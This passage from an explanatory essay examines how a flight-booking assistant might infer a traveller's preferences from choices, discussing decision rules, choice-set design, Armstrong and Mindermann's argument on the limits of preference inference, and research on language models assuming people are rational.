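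Yee and colleagues then tested the rules on new sets of phones. The rules picked a person's favourite out of four 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a flexible weighted sum. On older data about computers, the two methods were about equally good at picking favourites, but the weighted sum was better at predicting which of two computers a person would rank higher. When they restricted the weighted sum so that no weight could be more than four times another, it did clearly worse than the rules on both products. The profiles in the flight study are even more restricted, since no feature can matter more than twice as much as another unless the other doesn't matter at all. No profile fits a user who cares far more about price than duration but still prefers short flights.

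The most common criterion among the smartphone respondents was a price of $499. Almost half rejected phones at that price in one of their first three steps, and 26% did so in the first. Only about 5% began by accepting $99 phones. The respondents were students, and Yee and colleagues don't expect price to come first for every product. Still, a person with a price ceiling may often buy something cheap without looking for the cheapest, and a flight assistant that considers only the price rule and the weighted sum will misinterpret that person's choices too.

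These methods need far more data than a flight assistant gets. Ranking 32 phones yields 496 pairwise comparisons, whereas choosing one flight out of three yields two, or ten after five rounds. In a separate paper, on television sets, Jedidi and Kohli write that choices seldom give enough information to estimate one person's preferences, so they group similar people and estimate a rule for each group. The assistant could then start with the rules common among travellers similar to a new user, but this would not help a traveller who fits no group.

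### Better choice sets and direct questions

A system that can choose which flights to show can learn faster. It could offer a much starker trade-off between price and duration than C and D do, such as saving $90 by taking a journey over 15 hours longer. Under the softmax, a user with the true profile would choose the cheaper flight only about 5% of the time. If the user still takes it, a weighted sum that includes duration becomes very hard to believe.

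But such a set makes the misreading worse for a learner that doesn't consider the price rule. That one choice multiplies the odds favoring a strong preference for price alone over the true profile by about 13, compared with two for a choice of C over D. And no choice between a cheaper flight and a shorter one can distinguish a user who follows the price rule from one who cares only about price, since both always take the cheaper flight.

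Flights with the same price are more useful here, because the user has to choose between them by something other than price. Qiu and colleagues note that when two options differ in exactly one feature, the choice between them is direct evidence of a preference for that feature. If our user consistently takes the three-hour flight over an eight-hour one at the same fare, the system learns that duration matters after all. It still doesn't learn how much the user would pay for a shorter flight, which it needs to know to choose between C and D.

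The system could ask, preferably about a specific trade-off, such as "Would you pay $150 more to arrive five hours sooner?" This avoids the problem with five-point scales, which don't show how many dollars an hour is worth. But people may say yes and then book the cheaper flight. The system must then decide whether the answer or the booking is the better guide to what they want, and more bookings won't settle that.

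### The argument that behaviour is never enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this difficulty is a matter of principle. They describe a person by two things: a set of preferences and a "planner", meaning whatever turns those preferences into behaviour. Observers see only the behaviour. If a user takes the cheapest flight in every possible choice set, all these descriptions fit perfectly:

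- The user wants low fares and picks the best flight.
- The user wants *high* fares and always picks the worst flight by that standard.
- The user wants nothing in particular and takes the cheapest flight out of habit.
- The user mainly wants short flights but uses price as a shortcut.

More data can't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. For any preferences, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour. So however a system acts on the person's behalf, some preferences that fit the behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

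Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that choosing the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. Every description has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. An instruction to ignore the preferences and behave this way adds little to that minimum, so the habit description is among the simplest. A description in which the person wants exactly what they do and does it perfectly is also among the simplest. Reversing both the preferences and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so wanting high fares and always failing to get them is about as simple as wanting low fares and succeeding.

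They also argue that a realistic description is longer, since it must specify how strong each of a person's biases is. They call this claim a conjecture and support it with examples rather than a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, so their results apply only to languages they consider reasonable.

The argument would defeat a system that made no assumptions about people, but every practical system makes some. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. For flights, a system could assume that hardly anyone prefers high fares and that people's choices usually have something to do with what they want. These assumptions rule out the second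 and third descriptions and leave the first and fourth, which are the ones that matter in practice.

The user's own statements can help the system tell those two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to speech, since talking is behaviour, and they cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. To learn from an answer, the system has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Under that modest assumption, a traveller who complains about long flights while booking them fits the fourth description much better than the first.

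### What language models assume about people

Language models have their own assumptions about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each with two gambles. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rational choices at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with them at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

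Liu and colleagues also gave the language models the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' ranking experiment. For choices between candies, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes roughly rational choice. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, expect others to act rationally, which is not how people really act.

A language model with this expectation would tend to interpret the choice of a cheap ticket as a considered decision. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from choices among gambles and candies rather than flights, and from 2024 models. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same models' predictions about gambles were much less rational, and GPT-4 Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

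People don't always assume that others are rational. Just over half of those who saw Evans and colleagues' three trips did not take the two donuts as showing what the person really wanted, probably because the detour was a sign of resisting temptation. A booking system might look for similar signs. If a traveller filters out every flight over six hours and then takes the cheapest of the rest, the filter shows that they care about duration, even though the final choice does not.
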